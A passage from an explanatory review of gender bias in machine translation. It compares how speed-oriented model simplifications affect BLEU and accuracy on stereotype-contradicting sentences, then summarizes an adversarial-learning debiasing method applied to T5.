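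| Two decoder layers instead of six | 32.7 | 77.7% | 38.7% | 27.0 | 66.9% | 35.9% |
| Simplified attention | 32.9 | 78.6% | 37.8% | 27.1 | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| Less precise numbers | 32.7 | 79.8% | 41.4% | 26.1 | 63.2% | 33.2% |
| Fastest combination | 31.1 | 73.1% | 34.9% | 24.7 | 61.0% | 23.3% |

The fastest systems took about a fifth of the time. In German, BLEU fell by 9%, but accuracy on sentences that contradict the stereotype fell by 41%, so a developer who checked only BLEU would have missed most of the damage. Accuracy fell most for women in stereotypically male jobs, from 31.6% to 14.8%.

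Simplified attention had one of the clearest effects. It gives every word already in the translation the same weight, even important ones such as "hermana" (sister), so the decoder may lose some information about gender. This would explain why accuracy fell mainly where the gender cue contradicts the stereotype, while BLEU hardly changed.

Greedy search, which keeps only the most probable token at each step, made little difference. This is consistent with the explanation based on majorities, because the standard system's beam search also looks for the most probable translation. A better test would compare both search methods with random sampling, ideally on sentences without a gender cue.

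The corpus still matters in these experiments. It probably determines which gender a system uses by default, while the system's design affects how often a gender cue overrides that default. Some of the lost accuracy may not come from gender errors, since the score also falls when a translation is unusable, for example because the occupation is in the plural.

Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, changed what the system learns to do, without trying to balance men and women in the text. While they fine-tuned the language model T5 for translation, a second network predicted gender from T5's internal representation of each sentence. They penalized T5 when this representation made gender easier to predict. Accuracy on WinoMT rose from 53.5% to 64.9% in French and from 53.7% to 72.7% in German.

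They describe the approach as needing no extensive changes to the training data, but they selected 100,000 sentence pairs with gendered pronouns for each language and hid the pronouns in the source sentences. The stereotype gap also narrowed in French, from 15.3 to 9.0, but widened in German, from 1.5 to 7.3. The original gap in German may have been small because that system, too, translated nearly everyone as masculine.
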